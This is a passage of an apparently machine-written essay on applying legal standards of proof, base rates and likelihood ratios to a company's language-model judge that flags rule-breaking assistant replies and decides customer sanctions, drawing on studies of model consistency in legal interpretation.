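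Casey and Niblett think the court can apply the usual preponderance standard here and find that Xavier was driving. Either he was or he wasn't, and choosing the likelier answer leads to the fewest mistakes. They illustrate this with an urn of 80 black balls and 20 white ones. Someone draws all the balls without looking and guesses the colour of each. If she always guesses black, she is wrong 20 times. If she matches the proportions, by guessing black 80 times and white 20 times, she should expect to be right on 64 of the black guesses and 4 of the white ones. That makes 68 correct guesses and 32 errors. (Casey and Niblett give 28 errors, but their own figures of 64 and 4 imply 32.)

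Now suppose everyone agrees that Xavier was driving. The company has to pay only if he was its employee and not an independent contractor. Canadian courts decide this by weighing many factors, such as how much control the company had over him and whether he drove his own car. A system trained on past cases predicts an 80 percent chance that a court would call him an employee, meaning that courts would do so in 80 of 100 cases like his. If courts instead followed the prediction whenever it exceeded 50 percent, they would call the driver an employee in all 100. In Casey and Niblett's view, this would change the law rather than correct 20 mistakes, because the question has no correct answer for the courts to have missed.

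The change would affect people who never go to trial. If both sides put Pattie's chances at 80 percent, they should settle for around $800,000, but under the cut-off she is certain to win and the company should pay close to the full million. A plaintiff with a 49 percent chance, who could once have settled for nearly half her claim, would get nothing, while one with a 51 percent chance would get her full claim. Different statistical models can produce 49 and 51 percent from the same facts, so the parties would also fight over which model the court should use.

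A good argument for a cut-off is that Pattie's compensation shouldn't depend on which judge hears her case. Casey and Niblett acknowledge that courts may split 80 to 20 partly because some judges favour plaintiffs. But they also acknowledge that the split may reflect details the system never considered. In that case, some of the 20 contractors may have differed from Xavier in ways that matter, and a cut-off would erase a sensible distinction. We can't tell from the 80 percent figure which explanation is right.

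A company has more freedom than a court here because it wrote the rule and may change it. If 80 percent of readers think "take the usual amount" breaks the rule, the company can decide that the phrase always does. But it should make that decision openly, after considering the reply, instead of leaving it to a threshold.

### Three ways to avoid the cut-off

Casey and Niblett consider three other ways for courts to use predicted outcomes. A court could scale the award to the probability, so that Pattie would receive $800,000. Settlements would then stay roughly where they are, but a company with a 2 percent chance of losing would always have to pay something. Canadian judges already sometimes compensate an injured person for a possible future loss in proportion to how likely it is.

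Blocking can't be scaled, because a reply either reaches the customer or doesn't. The company could scale a sanction, such as the week in which only a pharmacist answers the customer's questions. But then a customer would lose the assistant for about three hours over conduct that 2 readers in 100 would call a violation. The company would give many people small punishments for conduct that nearly everyone finds acceptable.

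Alternatively, a court could hold defendants fully liable at random, in proportion to the prediction, so that 80 of 100 defendants like Pattie's would pay and 20 would not. This also preserves settlements, but it treats identical people differently by chance. It has a further defect for replies because a customer can ask again. If each attempt had an independent 20 percent chance of passing, a customer who tried five times would get the answer about two times in three.

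Courts could instead let the system decide only the easy cases, such as those below 5 percent or above 95 percent, and leave the rest to human judges. Someone would still have to choose those limits, and the more cases the system decides, the closer this comes to a plain 50 percent cut-off. Even at the extremes, a human judge would sometimes have disagreed with the system.

This last option carries over best to compliance verdicts, and it resembles the range for human review described earlier, but the right reviewer depends on the kind of doubt. A pharmacist who finds the missing half of a conversation can say whether it contained a dose. She has no special authority to decide whether "the usual amount" counts as personalised, and a colleague on the next shift may disagree with her. The company should send that question to whoever is responsible for the rule, because that person can settle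 it for every similar reply.

### How steadily language models read legal wording

An automated judge that returns only yes or no may already be choosing at random, even if nobody intended it to. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) collected 500 federal appeals decided by two-to-one votes. They used a model to condense each case into its facts and the best arguments for each side, then asked three other models which side should win. They put each question to each model 20 times, with identical wording and settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent.

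A legal expert who compared pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme liken this to a Virginia judge who lost his post after deciding a custody dispute by tossing a coin. The cases were deliberately hard, so a company should expect more consistent answers on ordinary replies. Newer models have since replaced all three models.

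A company can't assume that its judge wavers because the rule is unclear. All three models wavered on only 24 of the 500 questions, about twice as many as chance alone would produce, and most of the wavering was particular to one model. Agreement between models also doesn't show that they have read a rule correctly. Any two of these models agreed on 70 to 79 percent of answers, but each agreed with the court on only 46 to 54 percent.

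The phrasing of the question also affects the verdict. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 scenarios about whether an insurance policy covered a loss and asked each question in nine ways. Some versions reversed the order of the answers, and others asked whether the model agreed that the person was not covered. A model that understood the policy should have given the same verdict every time. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both verdicts across the nine versions.

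That result overstates doubt about the policies. Language models often misinterpret negation, and a question like "do you disagree that he is not covered?" is hard for people too. But even after Purushothama and colleagues excluded the four phrasings whose verdicts most often differed from the majority, the verdicts were unanimous in only a third of cases. Most of their models were small or lacked the later training that commercial assistants receive, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current automated judges.

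Stronger models also interpret rules differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether replies from OpenAI's models followed OpenAI's long document on how its models should behave. The possible verdicts were "compliant", "non-compliant" and "ambiguous". Each pair of judges agreed about 70 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

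Zhang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to different readings of the document's principles. This disagreement greatly affected the results. In the scenarios that divided OpenAI's models most, all five models gave a problematic reply 9.7 percent of the time if two of the three judges had to object, and 49.4 percent if one objection was enough. The researchers designed the scenarios to set one value against another, so ordinary conversations should produce less disagreement.

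*BMMS* (2026), a study of how well models follow written policies, used three models to judge GPT-4o on the same 40 tests. The judges found that it broke the strictest rules on 22.5, 35.0 and 42.5 percent of them. They ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, so they differed mainly in how strict they were. A company that changes its judge model may see its flag rate nearly double even if the replies and the rule stay the same.

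### Asking for the two probabilities separately

Breyer suggested that trial judges could keep the two doubts apart by asking juries to state their specific factual findings, so that it would be clear which parts of a verdict rested on evidence. A company can do the same with its automated judge by replacing the single question "did this reply break the rule?" with two, one about the facts and one about the rule.

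The question about the facts should avoid the rule's disputed words. For the dosing rule, it could be "How probable is it that the assistant told this customer how much to take?" The question about the rule should take the facts as given: "Assume the assistant wrote 'take the usual amount' to a customer who had given her age and kidney condition. Of 100 careful people who have read this rule, how many would say the assistant gave her a personalised dose?"

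Let *f* be the probability that the assistant told her how much to take, and *q* the share of readers who would call that a violation. If a reply that gives no amount can't break the rule on any reading, the violation probability is

*p* = *f* × *q*.

For the truncated conversation, *f* is 0.8 and *q* is 1, while for "take the usual amount" *f* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. Both products are 0.8, but the company needs the missing text in the first case and a ruling on what the rule means in the second.

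Using only the product can also lead to the wrong action. Suppose that *f* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.6, so that *p* is 0.57. In the earlier example, the company needed a probability of 60 percent to make the customer deal only with a pharmacist for a week, so at 57 percent it would do nothing. But if the person responsible for the rule decides that such replies are violations, the probability rises to 95 percent and the company should act. If she decides that they are not, it falls to zero.

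While the company waits for her decision, *q* is useful as a rough forecast of it. The threshold for blocking is 9.1 percent, so a *q* of 0.6 is a good reason to hold back similar replies until she has answered. For sanctions, the company has reason to follow the rule of lenity, because it wrote the rule, it could have written it more clearly, and the customer had no warning that it would adopt the stricter reading. If sensible readers are seriously divided over whether a customer's questions broke the terms of service, the company should not close her account, however certain it is of what she asked.

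A language-model judge may not apply lenity by default. The five judge models that He and colleagues tested tended to read rules broadly, though this varied by rule. A company that wants its judge to read a rule narrowly before punishing a customer should say so in the judge's instructions and use labelled examples to check that the judge complies.

The company can test *f* on a sample of recovered records, as it did when choosing its default, but it can test *q* only by asking people. Purushothama and colleagues compared models' answers with those of more than 1,300 people, about 30 for each scenario. GPT-4 with the plainest phrasing matched people best, and its probabilities could predict the majority's view in 83 percent of scenarios. Always predicting "covered" would have been right in 61 percent.

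GPT-4 sometimes badly misjudged how people would read a policy. In one scenario, an artist fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17 percent of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. A company should therefore put its most common disputes to a panel of people instead of relying on the judge's estimate of *q*. Even with a panel of 30, if 80 percent agree, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 95 percent.

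### When to amend the rule

If *f* is high and *q* is far from both 0 and 1 for many replies, the company should consider rewriting the rule. That won't help when *f* is uncertain, because new wording can't recover a missing message.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish two problems that rewriting a rule might address. A word is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings, and vague if it has one meaning with an unclear boundary. "Personalised" is ambiguous between a dose that the assistant calculated from the customer's details and any dose it gave after the customer had described herself. A definition can settle which meaning applies. But if the company chooses the broader one, the word is still vague, because it is unclear how much the customer must have said about herself. Even a definition that mentions age and kidney disease will leave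 readers divided over a customer who says only that she feels frail.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe a way to find unclear rules. A model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. When the verdicts conflict, the system sends the case to the policy's writers, since the policy may need revision. A company using this method should discard paraphrases that merely confuse the model, as the negated insurance questions did.

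Rewording rules can sharply reduce disagreement about how to apply them. A study by He and colleagues turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into rules and had five judge models apply them to real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The researchers then used a model to repeatedly reword five rules that had especially divided the judges, keeping versions that increased agreement. They measured disagreement on a scale from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. On 5,000 new conversations, average disagreement on these rules fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10.

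In the rewriting experiment, He and colleagues instructed a single model to interpret rules in 12 different ways, so different models or people might agree less. Rewriting a rule can also change what it requires. One version of a rule tells the assistant to discourage and oppose torture, while the other tells it only not to promote or condone torture. A neutral account of the history of torture could violate the first version but comply with the second. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new rules saw no substantial change in meaning, but a company should still have people who know why its rule exists make the same comparison.

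More detail does not always help. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), several models had to say which requirements an automatic checker could decide. Longer instructions with worked examples helped with regulatory text but not with rules for AI agents. Where they worked, they mostly moved the models towards one another and away from the right answer. Replacing the eight worked examples with eight equally correct ones raised the models' accuracy from 57.7 to 75.9 percent. A company that adds examples to its dosing rule should therefore compare its judges' verdicts with those of its pharmacists, not just count how often the judges agree.

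Shortening a rule can be as harmful as rewriting it. Some of the requirements that *BMMS* extracted from longer policies had lost an exception, which made models seem to break the rules more often than they did. If the full dosing rule allows the assistant to read back a doctor's prescription and the judge's copy omits that exception, the judge will flag permitted replies with high confidence. The company should check the judge's copy against the original before concluding that readers disagree.

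Gur-Arieh et al. have a deeper objection to treating disagreement as a fault to remove. When models differ over whether a reply benefits humanity, they argue, the rule has left a moral choice to the models, and reasonable people could choose differently. Rewording the rule until the models agree would hide that choice without making anyone responsible for it. He et al. accept that ambiguity can be legitimate, but think it is riskier in AI systems, which lack the appeals and published reasons that limit judges' discretion.

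For the dosing rule, the company can meet much of this objection by naming someone to make the choice and publishing her reasons. She should not decide by counting readers, because the 80 percent who call "take the usual amount" a violation are not estimating the chance of harm. The reply affects the customer the same way however people read the rule. The usual amount may be too much for a 74-year-old with weak kidneys, so the rule should forbid the reply in that case. Refusing a healthy adult who asks about a mild painkiller may do more harm than answering. The company can start blocking replies under the new reading at once, but it should judge customers' past conduct by the rule as they could have understood it then.

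## Base rates, statistical evidence and rules with several elements

A threshold on *p* assumes that proving something means showing that it is probable enough. Many philosophers and evidence scholars deny this, mainly by pointing to cases in which statistics alone make a claim probable enough to meet the legal standard, yet most people still think it hasn't been proved. A company faces the same problem when it keeps records of how often each customer has broken its rules. A customer's bad record can push the violation probability over a threshold even though it contains nothing about what the customer did this time.

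### Statistics that reach the legal standard

In an example by Laurence Tribe, a bus runs down Mrs. Brown, who is colour-blind, and nobody else sees the accident. The Blue Bus company owns 80 percent of the buses in town and Red Bus owns the rest. If she sues Blue Bus, there is an 80 percent chance that she has the right company, and a civil court requires only more than 50 percent. Few people think that she should win on that figure alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), the example is based on a real case, *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). The defendant was the only company licensed to run a bus line on the street, but the highest court of Massachusetts held that this was not enough to show that the bus belonged to the company, since other buses could have used the street.

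The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, so nobody can show who paid. The probability that any given spectator did not pay is 50.1 percent, so by the civil standard the organisers could sue all 1,000 people and win every time. Suing nobody would let 501 people keep money they owe, so the threshold does minimise errors, but it produces 499 wrong judgments that make people pay twice.

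Charles Nesson's criminal version has 100 prisoners in a yard, 99 of whom attack and kill a guard. No evidence identifies the prisoner who did not take part. Each prisoner's probability of guilt is 99 percent, well above the average figure judges give for proof beyond reasonable doubt. As Ross points out, courts sometimes convict on the word of one eyewitness, and psychologists have shown that eyewitnesses under stress are often much less than 99 percent reliable. Some defenders of probability thresholds conclude that the reluctance to rely on statistics is a bias that courts should overcome.

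### Evidence that the event itself produced

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the reluctance is reasonable because evidence should have a causal link to the fact it supports. If a witness says the bus was blue, she says so because a blue bus passed in front of her. But Blue Bus's share of the town's buses would have been the same whichever bus hit Mrs. Brown.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher connect this point to incentives. A spectator deciding whether to pay at the rodeo knows the evidence against her will be the same whether or not she pays, so a court that accepted the statistic would give her no reason to pay. Ross doubts that such cases are common enough to affect anyone's behaviour.

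Lee-Stronach (2023), in *Just Probabilities*, combines Thomson's causal link with formal methods of causal inference to argue that standards of proof are still probability thresholds, but that statistics alone cannot determine the probabilities. On this view, Mrs. Brown is wrong to treat the company's 80 percent share of the buses as the probability that one of its buses hit her. Günther, in *Legal Proof Should Be Justified Belief of Guilt*, also requires a high probability of guilt, but adds that the court must be justified in believing the defendant guilty, and that mere statistics cannot provide that justification.

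Ross tests such views with a longer version of the bus case, in which Blue Bus runs 75 percent of the buses. The bus that hit the pedestrian left marks from a brand of tyre used on 90 percent of blue buses and 5 percent of red ones, and lost a hubcap of a kind found on 96 percent of blue buses and 2 percent of red ones. All this evidence is statistical, yet it seems much less plausible than in the original case that Blue Bus should escape liability. Ross takes this as a problem for any general ban on statistical proof. But the result is consistent with Thomson's account, because the bus that hit the pedestrian left the marks and lost the hubcap. The figures about each fleet only help the court to interpret those traces.

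Refusing to accept statistical evidence can also be unjust. Many British workers developed fatal diseases after several employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos, and the workers could not show whose fibres had caused the illness. The courts let them rely on statistics about exposure and risk. Ross approves, because all the employers had been careless and the dying workers would otherwise have gone without compensation. The argument is much weaker for the prisoners, because a mistake there would punish an innocent man.

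Similarly, the company can rely on statistics to block a reply, because doing so blames nobody. Before it closes an account, it should ask whether its evidence would have been different if the customer had kept the rule. The words she typed would have been different, but the fact that people of her age often break the rule would not.

### Comparing two stories

Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, deny that courts use probability thresholds, except in a few well-defined kinds of case. On their relative plausibility theory, judges and jurors ask which side's story makes the most sense. They look at whether each story is coherent, whether it explains how things happened, how much of the evidence it covers and whether separate pieces of evidence point to it. Allen and Stein think this describes what courts already do and is the better method, because it matches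 how people ordinarily reason and focuses on the facts of the case instead of the general frequency of events.

Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, replies that the two sides are describing the same activity at different levels. Saying that jurors compare stories describes their task, and probability theory supplies a way of carrying it out, just as a particular sorting procedure is a way for a program to sort numbers. Lazic relies on a result by the physicist Richard Cox, who showed that judgments of plausibility must follow the rules of probability if they meet a short list of conditions. Roughly, the judgments can be ranked on a scale, do not depend on the order in which the evidence arrives, and never count the same evidence twice. The odds between two stories then measure how much more plausible one is than the other.

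Lazic also suggests how to quantify the qualities that Allen and Stein value. If the defence blames six unconnected strangers for one murder, the court can divide the probability of that story by a penalty for its complexity. If important evidence is missing, the court can reduce the strength it assigns to the rest. Lazic admits that choosing the size of these adjustments takes judgment. The reply therefore shows that probability can express what jurors do, but not where their numbers should come from, which is a large part of the complaint from sceptics about probability.

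Lazic challenges doubters to write a program that reasons by relative plausibility. A language-model judge comes close. The company can ask it which of two accounts of a conversation fits the record better, without mentioning probability. But this question can mislead when there are more than two possible accounts. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the assistant worked out a dose for the customer, a 35 percent chance that it quoted the leaflet and a 25 percent chance that it repeated her doctor's prescription. The violation is more plausible than either innocent account, but there is a 60 percent chance that one of the innocent accounts is true.

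If the judge compared the violation only with the repeated prescription, the odds would be 40 to 25, which looks like a 62 percent probability of violation. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), who defend probabilistic reasoning in judges' fact-finding, discuss a case of this kind with three rival explanations, each less than 50 percent likely, and conclude that the court can find none of them proved on the balance of probabilities. A company that asks its judge to compare explanations should therefore also ask for the combined probability of all the innocent ones.

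### Combining a base rate with evidence

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 75 percent, for instance, is odds of 3 to 1, or simply 3. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In Ross's bus case, Blue Bus runs 75 percent of the buses, so the odds before the evidence are 3 to 1. The tyre marks have a likelihood ratio of 90/5, or 18, and the hubcap has one of 96/2, or 48. If tyres and hubcaps vary independently within each fleet, the final odds are 3 × 18 × 48 = 2,592 to 1, a probability of 99.96 percent. The same evidence would make Blue Bus 99 percent likely to be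 responsible even if it ran only 10 percent of the buses.

For compliance verdicts, the odds before the evidence come from the base rate, the share of cases that are violations before anyone considers the particular evidence. If the base rate is *b* and the threshold is *p\**, the system should flag a case when

likelihood ratio ≥ [*p\** / (1 − *p\**)] × [(1 − *b*) / *b*].

The first bracket equals the cost ratio, which is 10 for closing an account. If 1 percent of customers commit the violation that would justify closure, the second bracket is 0.99/0.01, or 99. The evidence therefore needs a likelihood ratio of 990. Reaching even a 50 percent probability of a violation requires a ratio of 99.

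| Base rate | Ratio needed to reach 9.1 percent (blocking) | Ratio needed to reach 50 percent | Ratio needed to reach 90.9 percent (closing an account) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9.9 | 99 | 990 |
| 6.8 percent | 1.4 | 13.7 | 137 |
| 20 percent | 0.4 | 4 | 40 |

These ratios are harder to reach than they may look. Suppose a judge answers only "violation" or "no violation", catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless cases, so its flags have a likelihood ratio of 90. Among 10,000 cases with a base rate of 1 percent, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 violations and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless cases, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

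Readers can easily mistake the 1 percent for the chance that a flag is wrong, an error lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. In the encyclopedia's example, a defendant's blood matches blood from a crime scene, and an expert says that an unrelated person would have a 5 percent chance of matching. If the crime-scene blood had a 1 percent chance of being the defendant's before the test, the match raises that chance to only about 17 percent. A juror might wrongly conclude that it is 95 percent.

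### The likelihood ratio wall

The best-documented example of this problem in the courts is the risk scores that judges use to help decide whom to hold in jail before trial. In most places, only about 2 to 5 percent of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony before trial. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) calculates how accurate the scoring tools would have to be to predict these arrests. At a base rate of 3 percent, a "high risk" flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that existing tools reach between 2 and 6.

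With a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3 percent, a flag is right about 11 percent of the time. Judges would have to jail nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence, assuming jail always prevents it. Pollanen also used public data on 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida, scored by a commercial tool called COMPAS. Its "high risk" flags for violence had a likelihood ratio of 4.3. They were right 47 percent of the time, but only because the study counted violence more broadly and the base rate was 17.3 percent.

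Recalibration doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the probabilities more accurate but leaves people in the same order. The same people are still above any given cut-off, so the likelihood ratio of the flag doesn't change. A stricter cut-off may raise the ratio, but Pollanen thinks that with current tools it would have to be so strict that the tools would miss most of the people who go on to be violent.

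One may object that judges jail the most dangerous defendants, so the rate among those released is too low. Pollanen answers that even if the rate doubled from 3 to 6 percent, the required ratio would still be about 16. This answer is convincing for current tools, though the evidence on their accuracy comes mainly from one county and from published summaries of how well they rank people.

A language-model judge has an easier task than these tools because the reply it judges already exists. Any violation is usually in the text of the reply, whereas a criminal record cannot describe a future crime. The judge's likelihood ratio may therefore be far higher than 6, but the company still has to measure it, which takes many test cases if the ratio is high. If a judge catches 90 percent of violations, its flags reach a ratio of 990 only if it wrongly flags no more than about 1 in 1,100 harmless cases.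 Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,300 harmless cases with no false flags.

### Whether a past record should count

A company could raise its starting odds of a violation for customers who have broken rules before. This makes the estimate more accurate if the records are sound, since people who have broken a rule are often more likely to break it again. Whether the company should do this depends on what the verdict is for.

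*Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) compares a threshold for the final probability, which requires stronger or weaker evidence depending on the base rate, with a likelihood-ratio test, which requires the same strength of evidence from everyone. Kaplow argues that base rates matter for decisions that only control what happens next, such as licensing a drug or a nuclear plant. But where the aim is to influence how people behave beforehand, the best rule in Kaplow's model omits the base rate. It depends on how often harmful and harmless acts would produce the evidence, how many acts of each kind a stricter or laxer rule would discourage, and the gain or loss from discouraging each one.

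Allen and Stein object that deciding by the likelihood ratio is a mistake, because the final probability takes account of all the relevant information. They also think courts could never gather the facts about behaviour that Kaplow's rule requires. Their first objection is persuasive if the only goal is a correct verdict in the present case, but Kaplow explicitly rejects that as the goal.

Blocking a reply is like a licensing decision, so the base rate should count. Suppose the company updates the model behind its assistant, and the share of replies that break the dosing rule rises from 1 to 5 percent. The likelihood ratio needed to block a reply then falls from 9.9 to 1.9. The company is right to be more suspicious of the new model, and nobody is punished for either model's record.

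Closing accounts is different because base rates can lead a company to treat customers differently for the same conduct. Suppose two customers have sent the same messages, which have a likelihood ratio of 200. The company gives the first a base rate of 1 percent because she has a clean record, and the second 10 percent because she has broken rules before. The probability of a violation is then 67 percent for the first and 96 percent for the second, so the company would close only the second customer's account. Her past violations would be the only reason for the different outcome.

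U.S. courts generally do not let a prosecutor argue that a defendant probably committed this crime because he has committed others, but they do consider earlier convictions at sentencing. The company could do the same by using a prior probability of 1 percent for every customer when it decides whether she broke the rule, and looking at her record only when it decides what to do about it. With the same prior for everyone, the 90.9 percent threshold becomes a likelihood-ratio test with a critical value of 990. Neither customer would lose her account based on these messages.

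It still matters how rare violations are. The eighteenth-century Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria thought that courts should be harder to convince of serious crimes because fewer people commit them. Ross reads this as advice about what to believe, not as a higher standard of proof. A teacher may need more evidence to believe that her laziest student wrote an excellent exam, but she should mark it on the same scale as the others. Likewise, the 1 percent starting point means the company needs more evidence to find a violation, but it doesn't raise the standard of proof, and it applies to every customer alike.

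Records also reflect how closely someone has been watched. In Pollanen's simplified model, a tool flags people who have enough of ten risk markers, such as past arrests. Two groups have the same rate of violence, but the police watch one more closely. Among people who will not offend, each marker is present in 15 percent of the less-watched group and 35 percent of the other. A flag's likelihood ratio is 56.7 in the less-watched group and 4.2 in the other, so at a base rate of 3 percent, flags would be right 64 percent of the time in the less-watched group and 11 percent in the other. In the Broward County data, Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants and a false-flag rate 2.9 times as high. This fits the model but does not show that policing caused the gap.

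A company can create such a gap itself. If one mistaken flag raises a customer's base rate from 1 to 10 percent, the likelihood ratio needed to block her next reply falls from 9.9 to 0.9. The system would then block replies even when the evidence is neutral or slightly favours compliance. If each block also went on her record, the record would soon seem to confirm the first mistake. The company should count only violations that a person has confirmed, and estimate base rates from randomly chosen replies. If it adds the base rate after the judge has assessed a reply, it should also keep the record out of the judge's instructions so that the same history doesn't count twice.

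### Rules with two elements

Most legal claims require the plaintiff to prove several things, called elements. Allen and Stein give the example of a plaintiff who must show that the defendant agreed to deliver goods and that he failed to deliver them. Suppose each element is 70 percent probable and the two are independent, meaning that learning one would not change the probability of the other. On the usual understanding, the plaintiff wins, because she has proved each element by a preponderance of the evidence. But the probability that both elements are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the defendant more likely than not owes nothing. This is the conjunction problem, which Cohen used in 1977 to argue that legal proof is not about mathematical probability.

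Edward Cheng answers that a court should compare the plaintiff's story with each alternative story separately. Here the alternatives are an agreement without a breach (21 percent), a failure to deliver without an agreement (21 percent), and neither (9 percent). The plaintiff's story, at 49 percent, is more probable than any one of them. The philosopher Rafal Urbaniak objects that the defendant wins if any of the three is true, and their combined probability is 51 percent.

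Lazic multiplies the odds on each element, 0.7/0.3 × 0.7/0.3, and gets 5.4 to 1 in the plaintiff's favour. This is the ratio of the probability that both elements are true, 49 percent, to the probability that both are false, 9 percent. It leaves out the 42 percent chance that exactly one is true, in which case the plaintiff should lose. Lazic's better point is that requiring separate proof of each element is a policy choice that probability theory can neither justify nor refute. Probability theory can still show the policy's effect. With three independent elements at 70 percent each, the plaintiff would win although her whole claim was only 34 percent probable.

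The company has no tradition to respect here, and its losses depend on whether the customer broke the whole rule, so it should apply the threshold to the whole rule. Suppose that a customer must not ask for a personalised dose after the company has warned her not to. Everyone agrees on what the rule means, and the judge is 70 percent sure that she asked for such a dose and 70 percent sure that she had received the warning. The earlier example set a threshold of 60 percent for letting only a pharmacist answer her questions for a week. Each element passes that threshold, but if the two are independent, the probability that she broke the whole rule is only 49 percent. The expected loss would be 0.51 × 3, or 1.53, from imposing the restriction and 0.49 × 2, or 0.98, from doing nothing.

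Multiplying the two figures is correct only if the elements are independent. In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California reversed a robbery conviction partly because the prosecution had ignored this. A mathematician had multiplied the frequencies of features such as a beard, a moustache and a yellow convertible to get 1 in 12 million, although men with beards often have moustaches too. If two elements are each 70 percent probable, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent. The company can avoid the problem by asking its judge how probable the first element is, then how probable the second is if the first is true, and multiplying the two answers, which is correct whether or not the elements are independent.

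### Many rules at once

When a reply has to follow many rules, a small chance of breaking each one can combine into a large chance of breaking at least one. Suppose that ten rules apply and the judge gives each a 95 percent chance of having been kept. Each rule then has a 5 percent chance of having been broken, which is below the blocking threshold of 9.1 percent, so a system that checks the rules one by one sends the reply. But if the rules are independent, the probability that the reply kept all ten is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, which leaves a 40 percent chance that it broke at least one.

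If any violation has a loss of 10 and a needless refusal has a loss of 1, sending the reply has an expected loss of at least 4 and blocking it about 0.6, so the company should block it. The reply would fall below the blocking threshold only if the probability of violating each rule were under about 1 percent. A company that keeps adding rules without improving its judge will therefore block most of its replies or send many that break some rule.

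Independence matters even more here. The judge's 5 percent scores on ten rules may all come from one unclear sentence, in which case the reply could have a 5 percent chance of breaking all ten rules and a 95 percent chance of breaking none. If no two violations ever occur together, the chance of at least one could be as high as 50 percent. The company would send the reply at 5 percent and block it at 50. To see which figure is closer, it can collect replies with similar scores and have people check each one against every rule.

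Sanctions should rest on a separate verdict for each rule. Suppose a customer has a 60 percent chance of having broken each of three independent rules. The chance that she broke at least one is about 94 percent, which is above the threshold for closing her account. But the company could not tell her which rule she had broken, so she could not answer the accusation. A criminal jury returns a separate verdict on each charge, and it acquits a defendant who is probably guilty of something if no single charge is proved. The company should close an account only when one rule that it can name reaches the threshold. In the meantime, it can still block her replies based on the combined probability.

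## Getting a language-model judge to apply the threshold

A company that has worked out a threshold still has to make its judge use it. It could write the standard into the judge's instructions in legal language, such as "flag the reply only on clear and convincing evidence that it contains a personalised dose". It could instead give the judge numbers, either for the threshold itself or for how bad each of the two errors is. Or it could ask the judge only for the probability of a violation and have ordinary software compare that figure with the threshold.

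If the instructions include the standard of proof, the model has to estimate the probability, work out the cut-off and compare the two in one answer. The company sees only the verdict, so it can't tell which step caused a mistake. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that a system can't apply a burden of proof correctly unless it can assess its own certainty and recognise when the evidence falls short.

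### Legal words

In Kagehiro and Stanton's mock trials, jurors' verdicts varied with the standard of proof only when its definition contained a number. Language models might respond better to definitions in words, but a search of the literature in October 2026 found no experiment that gave a model the same cases under different legal standards, such as "beyond a reasonable doubt", and compared the verdicts.

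The closest work uses models as simulated jurors. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models decide 500 invented criminal cases while playing jurors with different backgrounds and political outlooks. The cases were meant to be arguable, and a practising lawyer checked them. On average, the most common outcome made up only 64.5 percent of the decisions on a case. Some of that disagreement comes from the roles the models were playing. The rest could come from different estimates of the probability of guilt or from different ideas of how much proof a conviction needs. Wu collected verdicts and reasons, which aren't enough to tell these two causes apart.

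The same problem affects claims that models are stricter than people. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* covers a study, led by the psychologist Pekka Santtila, in which GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided sexual assault cases. It reports that the models had a higher threshold for guilt than human jurors, but they would also have convicted less often if they had thought guilt less probable. Newer models have since replaced all three.

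UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* describes a mock trial in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok acquitted a teenager whom a human judge had convicted in the real case. Claude initially argued that the evidence fell short of proof "beyond a reasonable doubt", but using the phrase in an explanation doesn't show what probability of guilt would have been enough for a conviction.

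To follow a legal phrase, a model has to connect the words with some level of probability. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested this in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* by asking 19 models for a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven everyday phrases, ranging from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people do but usually gave higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 in earlier studies of people.

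Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number and asked for a phrase that described it, then separately asked what number the phrase stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was 4.5 points from the original number and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 15 points away. GPT-5.4 nano was off by 26.8 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but increased the differences between models. It also introduced new mistakes. In at least one trial, GPT-5.4 nano put "impossible" at 90 percent, apparently because it reversed the scale.

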